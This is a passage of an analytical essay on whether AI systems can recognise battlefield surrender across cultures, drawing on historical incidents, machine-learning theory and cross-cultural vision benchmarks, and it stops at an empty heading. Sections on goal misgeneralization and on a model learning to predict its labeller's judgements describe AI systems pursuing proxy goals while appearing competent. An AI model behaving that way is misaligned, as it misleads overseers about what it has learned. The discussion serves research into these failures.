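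Other crews accepted surrenders from the air. On 10 January 2007, six weeks before the Apache incident, a helicopter crew fired eight rockets at the truck of a group that had been planting a bomb. Two men got out and surrendered to the helicopter, and ground troops came and detained them. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism found other cases in which no troops were nearby and the crew stayed overhead until some arrived. The lawyer's rule was therefore bad law, and it poorly described what American pilots were doing that winter.

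The Apache case does not quite fit any of the three causes. The crew saw the sign and apparently believed it. The men died because somebody decided that it did not count as surrender, so a more accurate observer, human or machine, would have made no difference.

Logs like this one also have a serious weakness as evidence, because the people who write them choose what to include. On 31 July 2004, an American helicopter killed a man beside his car in Iraq. The log lists the weapons troops found at the scene, including a mortar tube and several rocket-propelled grenades, but has no mention of surrender. Leaked video of the attack shows the man getting out of the car with his hands behind his head. He may well have been a fighter, but killing him would still have been unlawful if he was surrendering. A developer who labelled the incident from the log alone would have marked him as not surrendering.

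### How often culture was the cause

Differences in culture or language clearly contributed to the deaths at Iraqi checkpoints and discouraged some Japanese soldiers from surrendering. They may also have increased the danger for Iraqis who did not know how American marines expected a prisoner to behave. At Goose Green, in the Iraqi trenches, at Kunduz, near Baghdad and in Gaza, where the two sides differed little in culture or language, poor visibility, haste, a mistaken rule and the expectation of a trick did more harm than unfamiliar gestures.

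These cases cannot give a reliable percentage because they are famous incidents rather than a random sample. Most come from wars involving Britain, the United States or Israel, whose armies publish inquiries and whose journalists pursue leaks. Investigators have seldom asked what a gesture meant to the person who made it, which is difficult to find out when that person is dead and his comrades are on the other side. They could easily have mistaken cultural misunderstandings for ordinary errors.

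Records rarely mention surrenders that people read correctly, except as a number of prisoners. Jasutis and colleagues note that 93,000 Pakistani soldiers surrendered to the Indian army in 1971 by laying down their weapons, and each of them had to depend on an opponent's restraint. The Boca House surrender is known in detail only because the officer who accepted it later described the whole battle. Because so many successes go unrecorded, famous failures make surrender look more dangerous than it usually is. Failures that leave no surviving witness make it look safer, and nobody knows which distortion is larger.

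To find out how much culture matters, researchers would have to compare how often surrenders fail when opposing armies have similar customs and when they have different ones. They would need a count of all attempted surrenders, including those the other side never noticed, and no army keeps such a count.

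## Why examples from one culture do not determine the concept

A developer can train a recognizer only on surrenders that somebody noticed and filmed. Suppose nearly everyone who surrenders in this footage raises their hands. A program could then reproduce nearly all the labels by learning that surrender means "hands raised", or by learning the correct rule, that it means "has stopped fighting and submits". Training on this footage would therefore do almost nothing to favor the correct rule. Philosophers call this underdetermination, which means that the evidence is compatible with more than one theory.

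### Two rules that fit the same footage

Machine-learning researchers often call such data underspecified. Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, made the idea exact by considering the set of rules whose average error on data like the training data is at most some small number ε. If ε is 2% and raised hands give the wrong answer for 2% of the people in the footage, the set contains both the rule about hands and the rule about submission. Developers usually test a program on clips they held back from training, but that test can't separate the two rules, because every rule in the set also does well on new clips of the same kind.

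Many chest X-rays of patients with a collapsed lung show the thin drain that doctors use to treat the condition, so a program can learn to detect the drain and then do badly on untreated patients. Footage of prisoners under guard could mislead a recognizer in the same way.

Training also tends to favour the simpler rule. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) describes a greedy process in which networks learn the simplest features first and then keep them. Arms above the head are visible in a single frame, while submission depends on where the weapon is, what the person did a moment ago and whether they obey orders. More footage of the same armies would probably not change this, though clips of soldiers surrendering in some other way might.

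### Two invented cultures

Suppose, using invented numbers, that in culture A, 98% of people who are surrendering raise their hands, and so do 2% of everyone else. In culture B, only 40% of people who are surrendering raise their hands, because most lay down their rifles and sit. Among people in B who are not surrendering, 10% have their hands up, perhaps to greet someone or to pray. A program trained in A has learned to report surrender whenever it detects raised hands.

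When half the people in the data are surrendering, the program correctly classifies 98% of those surrendering and 98% of the others in A, so its accuracy is 98%. In B it correctly classifies only 40% of those surrendering and 90% of the others, so its accuracy falls to 65%. It still detects hands perfectly, so a better camera would not help.

In most scenes, far fewer than half the people are surrendering. The table shows what happens among 1,000 people if 100 of them are.

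| | Culture A | Culture B |
|---|---|---|
| Surrendering, hands raised | 98 | 40 |
| Surrendering, hands not raised | 2 | 60 |
| Not surrendering, hands raised | 18 | 90 |
| Not surrendering, hands not raised | 882 | 810 |
| Chance of surrender if hands are raised | 98 of 116, or 84% | 40 of 130, or 31% |
| Chance of surrender if hands are not raised | 2 of 884, or 0.2% | 60 of 870, or 6.9% |

A program that was well calibrated in A would still report 84% in B, where the true figure is 31%. The last row matters more for the people who must be spared. In A, a person without raised hands is almost certainly not surrendering. In B, such a person is about thirty times more likely to be surrendering, and a program trained in A could not detect this difference.

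Little of this shows in the overall accuracy. In B, the program classifies 850 of the 1,000 people correctly but misses 60 of the 100 surrenders. A program that never reported a surrender would classify 900 people correctly.

### Lists of signs and learned appearances

A developer who knows about this problem still has to choose what the program should represent. The simplest choice is a list of signs, such as raised hands, a discarded weapon and a white flag, with a detector for each. Somebody has to collect the signs that every army and community uses. Anyone can read the list, and an officer who learns that a militia surrenders by sitting down can add that sign the same day. But the law does not limit surrender to a fixed set of signs, so the list will always be incomplete. Every addition also brings new false readings, because people sit down to rest too. A list also assigns each sign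 one meaning, but eight military manuals do not give the white flag a single meaning.

The developer could instead let training find whatever visual pattern separates the labelled clips. Nobody has to name the signs, and the program may learn combinations that an expert would overlook. But it needs labelled examples from every culture where it will be used, or from enough of them to generalize to the rest. Where the examples are insufficient, it fails without warning, because nobody can easily read the rule it has learned.

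Dwork, Hu and Shao (2025), in *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?*, studied a general version of the question of how many cultures are enough to learn from. In their theory, a "domain" is a source of data with its own patterns, such as a hospital, a country or an army. They proved that any type of rule learnable from ordinary examples is also learnable from a limited number of randomly chosen domains. The number needed grows at most roughly in proportion to a standard measure of how flexible the rules are.

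But the theorem assumes that a single rule works reasonably well in every domain. If a white cloth means surrender in one place and marks a Taliban patrol in another, there may be no such rule unless the program also has information about the setting. The domains must also be a random sample of those where the program will be used later, and armies do not choose their enemies at random. Even if both conditions hold, the guarantee allows the program to fail in a small share of domains. Dwork and her co-authors point out that an average error of 25% could mean no errors in three quarters of the domains and only errors in the rest. If each domain were a culture, the program would then miss every surrender in one culture out of four.

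### Working back from actions to intentions

Instead of matching appearances, a program could ask why a person would act in this way. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, proposed that people understand one another like this. An observer assumes that others choose reasonably efficient actions for their goals, and works backward from the actions to the goal with Bayes' rule:

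P(goal | actions, situation) ∝ P(actions | goal, situation) × P(goal | situation)

The first term on the right is how likely someone with that goal would be to act this way, and the second is how likely the goal was to begin with. Baker and his colleagues tested the idea by having people watch figures move through simple mazes and judge where they were heading. The model penalized each step slightly, so a detour away from one object counted as evidence that the figure wanted another.

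A soldier who leaves his rifle behind and walks into open ground takes a risk that makes little sense if he means to go on fighting. A program that reasoned about risks could work this out without any examples of people surrendering that way. This would be roughly what Strawson thought people do when they understand a warning that doesn't rely on a convention.

The calculation can treat culture as another unknown. Suppose an observer thinks a unit is equally likely to come from A or B, and that 10% of the people in view are surrendering. The probability that someone is surrendering is then 56% if his hands are raised and 3.5% if they are not. Then the observer learns that one member of the unit has already surrendered without raising his hands. Only 2% of surrendering people do that in A, against 60% in B, so the probability that the unit comes from B rises from 50% to 97%. For the next man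 whose hands are down, the probability of surrender rises from 3.5% to 6.7%. One confirmed case thus changes the program's estimates for the whole unit without retraining. The calculation still assumes that the unit comes from A or B, so it would treat soldiers with a third custom as if they came from one of the two.

*Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships* (Chen, Thomas and colleagues, 2026), the closest recent work, treats a relationship as the hidden fact. Participants interpreted stories such as one about two people biting from the same burrito, who might be close friends, very hungry, or unable to find a knife. The model counts physical effort plus social discomfort against an act, and the discomfort shrinks as the relationship becomes more intimate. Across six experiments with 1,554 participants, the model's predictions correlated with average human judgments at about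 0.99. A version without social discomfort could not explain why the same act meant different things between friends and between colleagues.

An army's customs could similarly affect how hard it is to surrender. Japanese soldiers in the Second World War learned that surrender was shameful, so not signaling surrender was weaker evidence that they wanted to keep fighting than it would have been for soldiers without that training. But Chen and colleagues set their food stories in American contexts and built the shared understanding of what intimacy permits into the fixed structure of their model. Such understandings may differ between armies, so a recognizer would have to learn them too.

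An action also means more when the person had other options. Putting down a rifle is better evidence of surrender if the soldier could have run. Chen and colleagues used a language model to suggest and rate the alternatives, and a separate probabilistic model for the inference. *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (2025) also combines the two kinds of model, and warns that deep learning alone may solve such tasks by shortcuts. Combining them does not remove the cultural problem, because a language model will probably suggest the options that are common in the cultures most represented in its training data.

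*NormGym* (2026) tests whether a program can learn an unfamiliar custom by watching. It places a learner among simulated agents who follow a norm that nobody has told it, and it uses 50 norms invented for these communities so that the learner cannot simply recall familiar ones. Seeing others comply narrows down what the norm might be, while seeing them punished shows directly what it forbids. A system for recognizing surrender would seldom get such direct evidence, since nobody corrects it when it overlooks a surrender. In *Cultural Adaptation within Repeated Social Interactions* (2026), language models with a memory of earlier encounters generally got better at following a culture's norms. Updating that memory more often did not help, probably because it amplified noise.

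Inverse planning also has weaknesses. Baker and colleagues call the problem ill-posed, meaning that actions alone do not determine the answer, and say that solving it requires strong prior knowledge of what people want. A man planning an ambush under a white flag tries to act exactly like a man surrendering, so the program would have to rely on its estimate of how common deceit is. An unconscious soldier is not planning anything, but a program that treats all behaviour as chosen might classify him as lying in wait.

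### Judging the elements of a legal test

The unconscious soldier is easier to handle if the program represents the legal test. A concept bottleneck model suits this approach. It first predicts a set of concepts that people have named, then predicts the final label from those concepts alone. For an enemy soldier, the concepts could be the elements of Article 41, such as whether he has clearly expressed an intention to surrender and whether he is abstaining from hostile acts. A lawyer could write the rule that combines them, and a separate rule for civilians, so the program would not have to learn either rule.

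An unconscious soldier and one with his hands up look nothing alike, but both would pass this test. The evidence for each element can also vary while the element stays the same. In A, the detector for "has clearly expressed an intention to surrender" might rely mostly on hands, and in B on a man sitting beside his rifle. If the program made a mistake, an investigator could see which element it got wrong. However, someone with legal training has to label every element in every clip.

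These models sometimes use information other than the meaning of their concepts. Suppose the program gives "has clearly expressed an intention to surrender" a score of 0.93 instead of a yes. The exact number can carry extra information, such as whether guards are present, and the final step may learn to use it. Researchers call this leakage. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) tests for it by shuffling the concepts, after which a model that relied on their meaning should do no better than guessing. One design, LF-CBM, failed badly because its final step derived the answer from continuous concept scores. The paper's proposed design showed no sign of leakage.

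A good leakage score can mislead. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) found a model that scored near zero only because it bypassed its concepts and predicted the label from the image. Correcting a concept by hand to fix errors can also have unpredictable effects, which *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (2025) lists among the main limitations of these models.

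For surrender, a more serious problem can occur even without leakage. *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) shows that concept detectors can become unfaithful when their training data differs from the data they are later used on. If a man in B surrendered by sitting beside his rifle, a detector trained in A would miss it, and the system would then apply the legal rule correctly to a false finding. Separating the elements of the rule shows where culture matters but does not supply the missing cultural knowledge. It is probably best to keep the legal test as the top layer and to assess the element about intention using inverse planning, with culture as an unknown.

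### What stays the same across cultures

Whatever the program represents, parts of it will still learn from examples, and developers want those parts to avoid shortcuts. Suppose that in both cultures, A and B, 90% of people who surrender also put their rifles out of reach, and 1% of others do. On balanced data, this cue gives the right answer 94.5% of the time in either culture.

If a program trained only in A had to choose one cue, it would choose hands, which are right 98% of the time there. With equal amounts of data from A and B, hands would average 81.5% and the rifle would be more accurate. But if nine tenths of the data came from A, hands would average 94.7% and again be slightly more accurate than the rifle. A small amount of foreign footage may therefore not change which cue the program chooses if training only minimizes the average error.

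*Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019) proposed looking instead for features on which the same classifier is best in every environment. Developers divide the training data into these environments, for example by country or army. Raised hands fail this requirement because they deserve much more weight in A than in B, whereas the rifle meets it. In the paper's theory, the number of environments needed grew in proportion to the size of the learned representation, but two were often enough in its experiments.

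Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski later proved, in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2020), that in a simple linear setting invariant risk minimization needs more environments than there are features that vary between them. If cultures differed in ten cues, developers would need data from at least eleven cultures. With only ten, the program would still rely on cues it should ignore. They also showed that in more complex settings the method could fail wherever conditions were different enough from those in training. Where a cue's meaning had reversed, accuracy could fall almost to zero. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) added that the practical version can fail even with representative environments, because it checks for a condition slightly different from invariance.

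More recent work suggests that variation between environments matters more than the number of environments. In *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how much the misleading cues change from one environment to another. If these cues do not change at all, no amount of data is enough to identify the reliable ones. In one of their models, the number of examples needed from each environment is inversely proportional to the square of this variation, so halving the variation quadruples the number needed. Footage from one militia that does not teach raised hands as a sign of surrender could therefore be more useful than footage from five allied armies that all do.

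Their theory mostly covers linear models with normally distributed data. The number of environments still matters even when they are varied, since one of their guarantees requires at least one more environment than there are misleading features, much as Rosenfeld and colleagues found. The environments also have to differ in the right respects. For example, a program cannot learn about white cloth from differences in how people use their hands, even if those differences are wide.

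Requiring invariance can also endanger someone like De Preux's surprised soldier, who raises his hands while still carrying a weapon. In A, his raised hands are excellent evidence of surrender, but a program that used only cues with the same value everywhere would ignore them and detect only an armed man. Treating culture as an unknown is safer in this respect, because the program keeps the local sign and adjusts how much weight to give it.

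### Keeping more than one hypothesis

If the training data fit two rules equally well, a program can keep both until further information distinguishes them. DivDis, introduced by Lee and colleagues in 2022, trains a network with several output "heads", each of which makes its own predictions. Every head must fit the labelled data, but training also pushes the heads to make statistically independent predictions about unlabelled examples from the new setting. The predictions need to be independent rather than simply opposite because a rule and its exact reverse depend on the same cue.

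The example used to explain DivDis has training photographs of cows on grass and camels on sand. One head of the model may learn to recognize the animal and another the background, and a single labelled picture of a cow in the desert shows which head is right. In experiments where the misleading cue matched the label perfectly during training, DivDis with four labels from the new setting outperformed two other methods that used 128.

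If the heads of a surrender recognizer disagree about a clip of a man sitting beside his rifle, developers could show the clip to someone who knows his army, which would use scarce expertise efficiently. However, the method needs unlabelled footage from the new culture in advance, and an army entering an unexpected war may have none. It also works only if one of the heads has found the right rule.

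*Concept Extrapolation* (2023) names the broader goal of safely extending a concept beyond the setting in which a system learned it. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) tried this on a video game in which the coin was always at the right-hand end during training. A standard program learned to go right. When the researchers moved the coin, the program collected it in 59% of levels, barely more than the 56% for a simple script that kept moving right. Their own program examined new levels without being told the score and formed two hypotheses about the goal, which were reaching the right-hand end and getting the coin. After a person chose between them, it collected the coin in 72% of levels. Without that answer, it pursued the average of both goals and collected the coin in 65%. The algorithm is proprietary, which makes the result harder for outsiders to check.

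Averaging is less suitable for surrender. If a man scores 1 under one hypothesis and 0 under the other, the average is 0.5, and whether the program spares him depends on the chosen threshold. A more protective policy would spare anyone who counted as surrendering under either hypothesis, but it would produce more false readings.

Researchers have since improved parts of this approach. *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* (2025) shows that common formulas for making models disagree do not reliably maximize disagreement, and proposes a replacement. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* reports that collections of networks directly rewarded for differing from one another outperformed collections of separately trained networks, which were already a strong baseline.

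*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) focuses on the rare situations in which the intended goal and its substitute lead to different actions. It assumes that developers can train systems in those situations and have a reliable signal of the right response. Neither assumption is safe here, because developers can hardly simulate how an unfamiliar militia surrenders, and the people they ask may disagree about the right response.

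### Whose labels count

All of these methods rely on labels at some point, and a program can learn the labellers' habits as well as the concept. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a program trained on an engineer's labels of whether computer code is correct. The program may learn to predict which code is correct, or which code the engineer would call correct. If the engineer's labels are all accurate, these predictions match in training, but they differ on code with faults too subtle for the engineer to notice. The paper proves that no training method based only on a system's behaviour can rule out with certainty that the system has learned to predict the labeller's judgements instead. If the mistakes in the labels follow a learnable pattern, a sufficiently capable program will reproduce them.

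Labellers from A who regularly overlooked seated surrenders would make such mistakes. Developers often settle disagreements between labellers by majority vote. If seven labellers from A and three from B watched the man sitting beside his rifle, they would vote seven to three that he was not surrendering, and the developers would discard the three best-informed answers as noise. *The Consensus Trap* (2026), a review of labelling practices, concludes that majority votes typically default to a Western, white, male perspective.

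The effects are clearest in research on offensive language. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) examined posts that people had labelled hateful, offensive or neither. About 43% of disagreement was over whether a post was hateful or offensive. Programs trained on the majority labels were over 22 percentage points less accurate on disputed posts than on agreed ones. Giving the program a separate output for each labeller widened the gap to 28 points, so keeping everyone's answers did not solve the problem by itself.

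Asking only people from B would not produce a single answer either. In *Beyond Cultural Knowledge* (2026), native Arabic speakers rated the cultural appropriateness of chatbot responses from 1 to 5, and each of the 50 most disputed responses received both a 1 and a 5. These cases show how widely speakers of one language can disagree, but because the researchers selected them for disagreement, they don't show how often this happens. A conscript and a farmer from the same country might disagree as sharply about what counts as surrender.

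Many researchers now treat disagreement among labellers as information, an approach known as perspectivism. *Unpacking the Eye of the Beholder* (2026) separates disagreement that better study design could resolve from disagreement that reflects who the labellers are. For the second kind, a "strong" perspectivist would train a program to predict how different groups would answer. This makes sense for offensiveness, where there may be no single right answer. It is less helpful for protected status, because whether a soldier is protected or a lawful target does not depend on who is labelling.

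The question would be better divided into three parts. Any careful viewer can say what a person did, and a clearer picture or more time will settle many disputes about it. People from the person's own army or community are the best judges of what he meant. Whether a reasonable opponent should have recognized that meaning is a legal judgment, which labellers cannot settle by vote. The court that tried von Ruchteschell handled a similar question by hearing naval officers from both sides.

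Developers can train a recognizer on more than the legal label. If an attacker could not reasonably have understood that a seated person was surrendering, he may have broken no rule by firing, but the law did not require him to fire. A developer can therefore train the recognizer to spare anyone whom informed members of that person's own community would see as surrendering, and keep the narrower legal label for judging who was at fault.

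## Tests of trained models in unfamiliar places and cultures

A program that has learned to detect raised hands gives the same answers as one that has learned to recognize submission, until someone surrenders without raising their hands. Researchers tell such programs apart by testing them on cases missing from the training data. They have done this with video games, household objects, pedestrians and rude gestures, but apparently not with surrender.

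### Skilled programs with the wrong goal

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues describe the CoinRun experiment, in which a program learned to run to the right instead of fetching a coin. After they moved the coin, the program still dodged enemies and obstacles, so it had kept its skill but pursued the wrong goal. They call this goal misgeneralization and distinguish it from a loss of skill, in which a program may get stuck or die in new levels.

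Goal misgeneralization is harder to notice because the program still looks competent. A recognizer in an unfamiliar country might track every person and locate every hand, and an operator could easily conclude from this that it was also correctly interpreting what those people were doing.

It can also be hard to predict which goal a program will learn. In another experiment, a program learned to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze. The researchers then gave it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem, and it went to the gem 89% of the time, although nothing in the task had favoured colour over shape.

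More varied training helped. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the failure. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that a program trained with coins placed anywhere in the last fifth of each level could find them anywhere in a level.

The coin is an unusually easy case, so a little foreign footage may not be enough for a recognizer. The coin marked success in every level, so the exceptions were evidence only against running right. No known sign of surrender is that reliable. In the invented example of cultures A and B, a program would still use raised hands as its cue even if a tenth of the footage came from B.

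### Household objects in rich and poor homes

In *Does Object Recognition Work for Everyone?*, DeVries, Misra and colleagues (2019) reported an early test across countries. They gave six image-recognition systems, five of them commercial, photographs of household objects from 264 homes in 54 countries. They counted an answer as correct if any of a system's top five guesses matched the object. Accuracy was about 10 percentage points lower for homes with a monthly income below $50 than for those above $3,500, and about 15 points lower for Somalia and Burkina Faso than for the United States. One system's guesses for soap in a Nepali home were food, cheese, bread, cake and sandwich.

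DeVries and colleagues suggested two causes: popular training sets contained far too few photographs from Africa, India, China and South-East Asia, and their compilers had mostly searched in English. Searching for the same word in Hindi returns visibly different pictures. A developer who searched news archives for the English word "surrender" would probably get a similarly narrow sample.

Six years later, Nwatu, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Culture Affordance Atlas*, used a larger version of the same collection to test CLIP, a widely used model from 2021 that matches pictures with text. CLIP still did better on pictures from richer homes. The labels were part of the problem, because the collection named some objects after a Western equivalent. For example, it filed a clay pot for keeping food cool under "refrigerator".

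The researchers then described each object by its function, such as "object that provides a place to sleep" instead of "bed". This narrowed the gap between richer and poorer homes by a median of 6 points, and by 11 points in a newer model. However, CLIP's overall recall, the share of the right pictures it found, went down. When the researchers described toilet paper as something that "provides a means to clean oneself", CLIP also returned cleaning equipment. Using the name and the function together improved recall for poorer homes and slightly reduced it for richer ones.

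Surrender is also better defined by function than by appearance. A search for "soldiers giving up the means to fight" might find a surrendering unit that sits beside its rifles, which a search for "hands up" would miss. It might also wrongly return soldiers who have put their rifles down to eat.

### Pedestrians and traffic gestures

Surrender is something people do, so tests on objects have limited relevance. The closest well-studied civilian task may be predicting whether a pedestrian is about to cross the road, as driverless cars must. Gesnouin, Pechberti and colleagues (2022), in *Assessing Cross-dataset Generalization of Pedestrian Crossing Predictors*, trained programs on one collection of footage and tested them on another. The programs generalized poorly, regardless of how well they had done on footage like that used to train them.

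A model may transfer poorly between datasets for reasons other than culture, since cameras, weather and street layouts also differ. The two most popular datasets cover little of the world. According to *TrajFusionNet* (2025), one was recorded in North America and Europe, and the other in Toronto in clear weather.

For *Pedestrian Intention and Trajectory Prediction in Unstructured Traffic Using IDD-PeD* (2025), Bokkasam, Gangisetty and colleagues filmed more than 5,000 pedestrians in dense Indian traffic and tested eight programs that predict whether a pedestrian will cross. A program's score is the chance that it rates a random pedestrian who crosses as more likely to cross than a random one who does not, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The best program scored 0.71 on the Indian footage and 0.86 on footage from Toronto. Another program matched it on the Toronto footage but scored only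 0.61 on the Indian footage.

The lower scores on the Indian footage are weaker evidence about culture than they look. The researchers seem to have retrained the programs on each collection. If so, the scores show that Indian traffic is harder to predict, not that Canadian habits misled the programs. The Indian footage also includes night scenes, on which the best program scored 0.65, compared with 0.74 by day.

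In the Toronto footage, cars usually give way to a pedestrian who has started to cross, but in the Indian footage they often drive on, and the pedestrian hesitates or turns back. The meaning of a pedestrian's first step therefore depends partly on what the pedestrian expects the driver to do. Similarly, a soldier who puts down his rifle may run if he thinks the other side is about to shoot, and an observer could wrongly conclude that he never meant to surrender.

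Small details can also change the meaning of a pedestrian's hand gesture. *Gesture Matters* (2026) lists a hand raised overhead as a signal to stop and a hand at head height as thanks or a greeting. In *Can Vision-Language Models Understand and Interpret Dynamic Gestures from Pedestrians?*, Bossen, Møgelmose and Greer (2025) tested whether small open models could classify traffic gestures on video without special training. The models scored between 0.14 and 0.39 on F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that falls with both misses and false alarms. Licensed drivers scored 0.70.

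That test used only eight clips of one actor against a white wall, and it did not compare countries. The researchers also informally tried a few online model demos. In one, ChatGPT-4o described a girl as raising one arm when both arms were at her sides. A recognizer that made the same mistake could wrongly detect surrender even if there were no difference in customs.

### Gestures that offend in some countries

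Image models that can answer questions can be tested on customs as well as objects, but most researchers have tested only objects. In *Cultural Evaluations of Vision-Language Models Have a Lot to Learn*, Yadav, Tilton and colleagues (2025) examined 35 recent papers on image models and culture. They argue that cultural tests often cover only naming things such as food and clothing, and that few test gestures.

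*Mind the Gesture* (Yerukola, Gabriel and colleagues, 2025) presents MC-SIGNS, a dataset of 288 gesture-country pairs covering 25 conventional gestures and 85 countries. None of the gestures is a sign of surrender. Of the pairs, 181 came from travel advice, workplace etiquette guides and anthropological studies. Because such sources seldom mention where a gesture is harmless, the dataset also includes 43 pairs for the United States and Canada and 64 that language models suggested.

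The researchers aimed to have five people label each combination as hateful, offensive, rude, not offensive or "unsure". The raters judged whether other people might take offence, not whether they would themselves. They also explained what the gesture meant and where it would cause trouble. A gesture counted as offensive if at least three raters gave it any of the negative labels, or if at least one called it hateful.

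This rule protects a well-informed minority better than a majority vote does, and developers of a recognizer might want a similar rule for unfamiliar signs of surrender. However, the raters came from the country's region but not necessarily from the country itself, so some were judging their neighbours' customs.

In the main test of image-reading models, each model received a picture of a gesture and the name of a country. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024, flagged 87% of the offensive gesture-country pairs (its recall), but it also wrongly flagged 58% of the harmless ones, which gave it a specificity of 42%. A program that flagged everything would have a recall of 100% and a specificity of zero, so GPT-4o's 87% partly reflects a general tendency to flag gestures.

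More context did not help. The researchers added a short scene to each question, choosing settings where an offensive gesture would offend and a harmless one would be appropriate, so the scene pointed towards the right answer. GPT-4o and two other models that already flagged too much flagged even more, and their specificity fell to between 15% and 33%. Giving a model more information about a scene may therefore not be enough to resolve ambiguous signs of surrender.

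The danger of such a tendency would depend on what the model was flagging. A model that labeled too many people as protected would mostly err by sparing them, while one that labeled too many as hostile would miss surrenders.

#### When the question assumes an American meaning

Ten of the gestures are harmless in the United States but offensive elsewhere. Americans cross their fingers to wish someone luck, for example, but the gesture can be deeply offensive in parts of Vietnam. For these ten, the researchers described the American meaning and counted how often a model accepted or produced the gesture where it would offend.

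| Kind of model | Example of the task | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| Image generators | Draw a person in Vietnam using a hand to wish someone luck | 60.5% and 84.1% |
| Text-only models | Name the gesture for wishing someone luck in Vietnam | 19.0% to 69.0% |
| Image-reading models | Say whether a pictured gesture can wish someone luck in Vietnam | 12.9% to 90.5% |

Only some models, including the image generator DALL-E 3 (84.1%) and GPT-4o (82.8%), had error rates above 80%. The image-reading models answered yes or no about a gesture they were shown, rather than choosing one themselves. The right answer was apparently always no, so a model that always answered no would have made no errors. Some models' low error rates may therefore not reflect any knowledge of Vietnam.

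GPT-4o's two results suggest that it lacks a stable understanding of gestures. It flagged most offensive gestures when asked about offence, but approved most of them when the question suggested a friendly American meaning. The comparison is rough because the second test used only ten of the 25 gestures. Even so, a recognizer might give different answers about the same man depending on whether it was asked "Is he surrendering?" or "Is he a threat?" Developers would need to test both wordings.

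### Pairs of pictures that differ in one detail

*NORMVIZ* (Yerukola, Harel-Canada and colleagues, 2026) tests a wider range of customs and is harder to pass using shortcuts. It contains 3,272 pairs of images from 16 countries, and the images in each pair differ in the culturally important behaviour. In one Japanese example, a guest gives a plate decorated with four fish in one image and three in the other. The plate with four is offensive because the Japanese word for "four" sounds like the word for "death".

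The researchers started from written descriptions of customs and kept those that a single picture could show. AI tools generated or edited most of the images, and only 7.2% of the pairs are real photographs. Three people from the relevant country checked each pair. They labelled each image as culturally appropriate, inappropriate or neutral, and could disagree with the label the researchers had intended. Fewer than four in ten of the candidate pairs passed the checks.

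A model received each image separately, along with the name of the country, and had to choose one of the three labels. It scored a point only if it labeled both images in a pair correctly. Contrastive pairs are meant to expose a program that, for example, labels every gift in Japan appropriate. Such a program would get many single images right but score zero on pairs, because the two images always have different labels.

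Google's Gemini 3 Flash scored highest of the 21 models, getting both images right in 25.3% of pairs. GPT-5.2 scored 22.7%, and the older GPT-4o scored 16.3%.

A program choosing at random among the three labels would get a third of images right, and both images right in a ninth of pairs, or 11.1%. Because 63.7% of pairs contain one appropriate and one neutral image, a program choosing at random between only those two labels would get a quarter of those pairs right, or 15.9% of all pairs. Twelve of the 21 models scored lower than that, and GPT-4o scored barely above it.

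Gemini's score is not as bad as it sounds. A model that got half of single images right, with independent errors, would get both right in 25% of pairs. That is better than guessing, but far from good enough for deciding whether to fire.

GPT-4o also seems to have erred in opposite directions on the two tests. It flagged far too many gestures on MC-SIGNS but must have missed most of the violations on NormViz, where its F1 score for inappropriate behaviour was only 0.21. A program that called every image inappropriate would have scored about 0.31. A model's tendency to over-warn or under-warn on one test is therefore a poor guide to what it will do on another.

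Of the 21 models, 17 did worse on Kenya and India than they did overall. But 15 also did worse on the United States, and Egypt, Brazil and Argentina were among the easier countries, so the results did not split simply between Western and other countries. The models had more consistent trouble with real photographs, which are closer to what a recognizer would receive. Gemini's F1 score fell from 0.58 on generated images to 0.37 on photographs.

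#### Seeing the detail and knowing the custom

A model can fail such a test because it does not detect the fourth fish or because it has not learned that four is unlucky. To separate these causes, the researchers gave models a written description of each image. GPT-5.2's score rose from 22.7% with the image alone to 37.8% with both image and description, and to 45.3% with the description alone, the best result of any model. Gemini's score rose from 25.3% to 32.7% and 40.8% under the same conditions.

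Perception was clearly part of the problem, since adding a sentence of text to the image raised GPT-5.2's score by about two thirds. Removing the image raised the score further, which is more surprising. Yerukola and colleagues think the image acts as noise because models have learned to connect pictures with general descriptions but not with cultural ones.

Yet GPT-5.2 still failed on more than half of the pairs when the scene was described in words, such as "A pair of chopsticks standing upright in a bowl of rice". It apparently did not know, or did not apply, the local norm. The researchers conclude that knowledge of norms is the harder barrier. This is probably right, although some of the remaining failures may come from debatable labels, since "appropriate" and "neutral" are not sharply distinct.

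Besides replacing the images, the descriptions singled out the detail that mattered and left out most of the others, because they were the texts that the researchers had used to generate or find the images. A recognizer would not have this help unless someone told it that a man has put his rifle out of reach, and not that he has a beard or is standing near a wall. A useful further test for surrender would also give the model a written description of the local custom, since an army that knew how a militia surrenders could write it down.

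Fine-tuning, or further training on new material, improved the scores of two small open models. The researchers generated about 64,000 images of other customs, with written explanations, and trained the models on them. The smaller model's score rose from 14.9% to 27.7% and the larger's from 19.6% to 26.7%, both above Gemini 3 Flash. The researchers had filtered out customs that appeared in the test, so the models could not simply have memorized the answers.

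The smaller model improved most in South Asia, South-East Asia and sub-Saharan Africa, by 15 to 25 points, but lost 11.5 points on Argentina. It started below the 15.9% that blind guessing can reach, so it could have gained just by using the three labels more sensibly. It is therefore unclear how much of the improvement came from cultural knowledge.

Google and OpenAI have released stronger models than Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.2, so these scores may understate what current models can do. The method of scoring pairs should remain useful for longer than the findings about particular models' weaknesses, which will date quickly.

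### From etiquette to surrender

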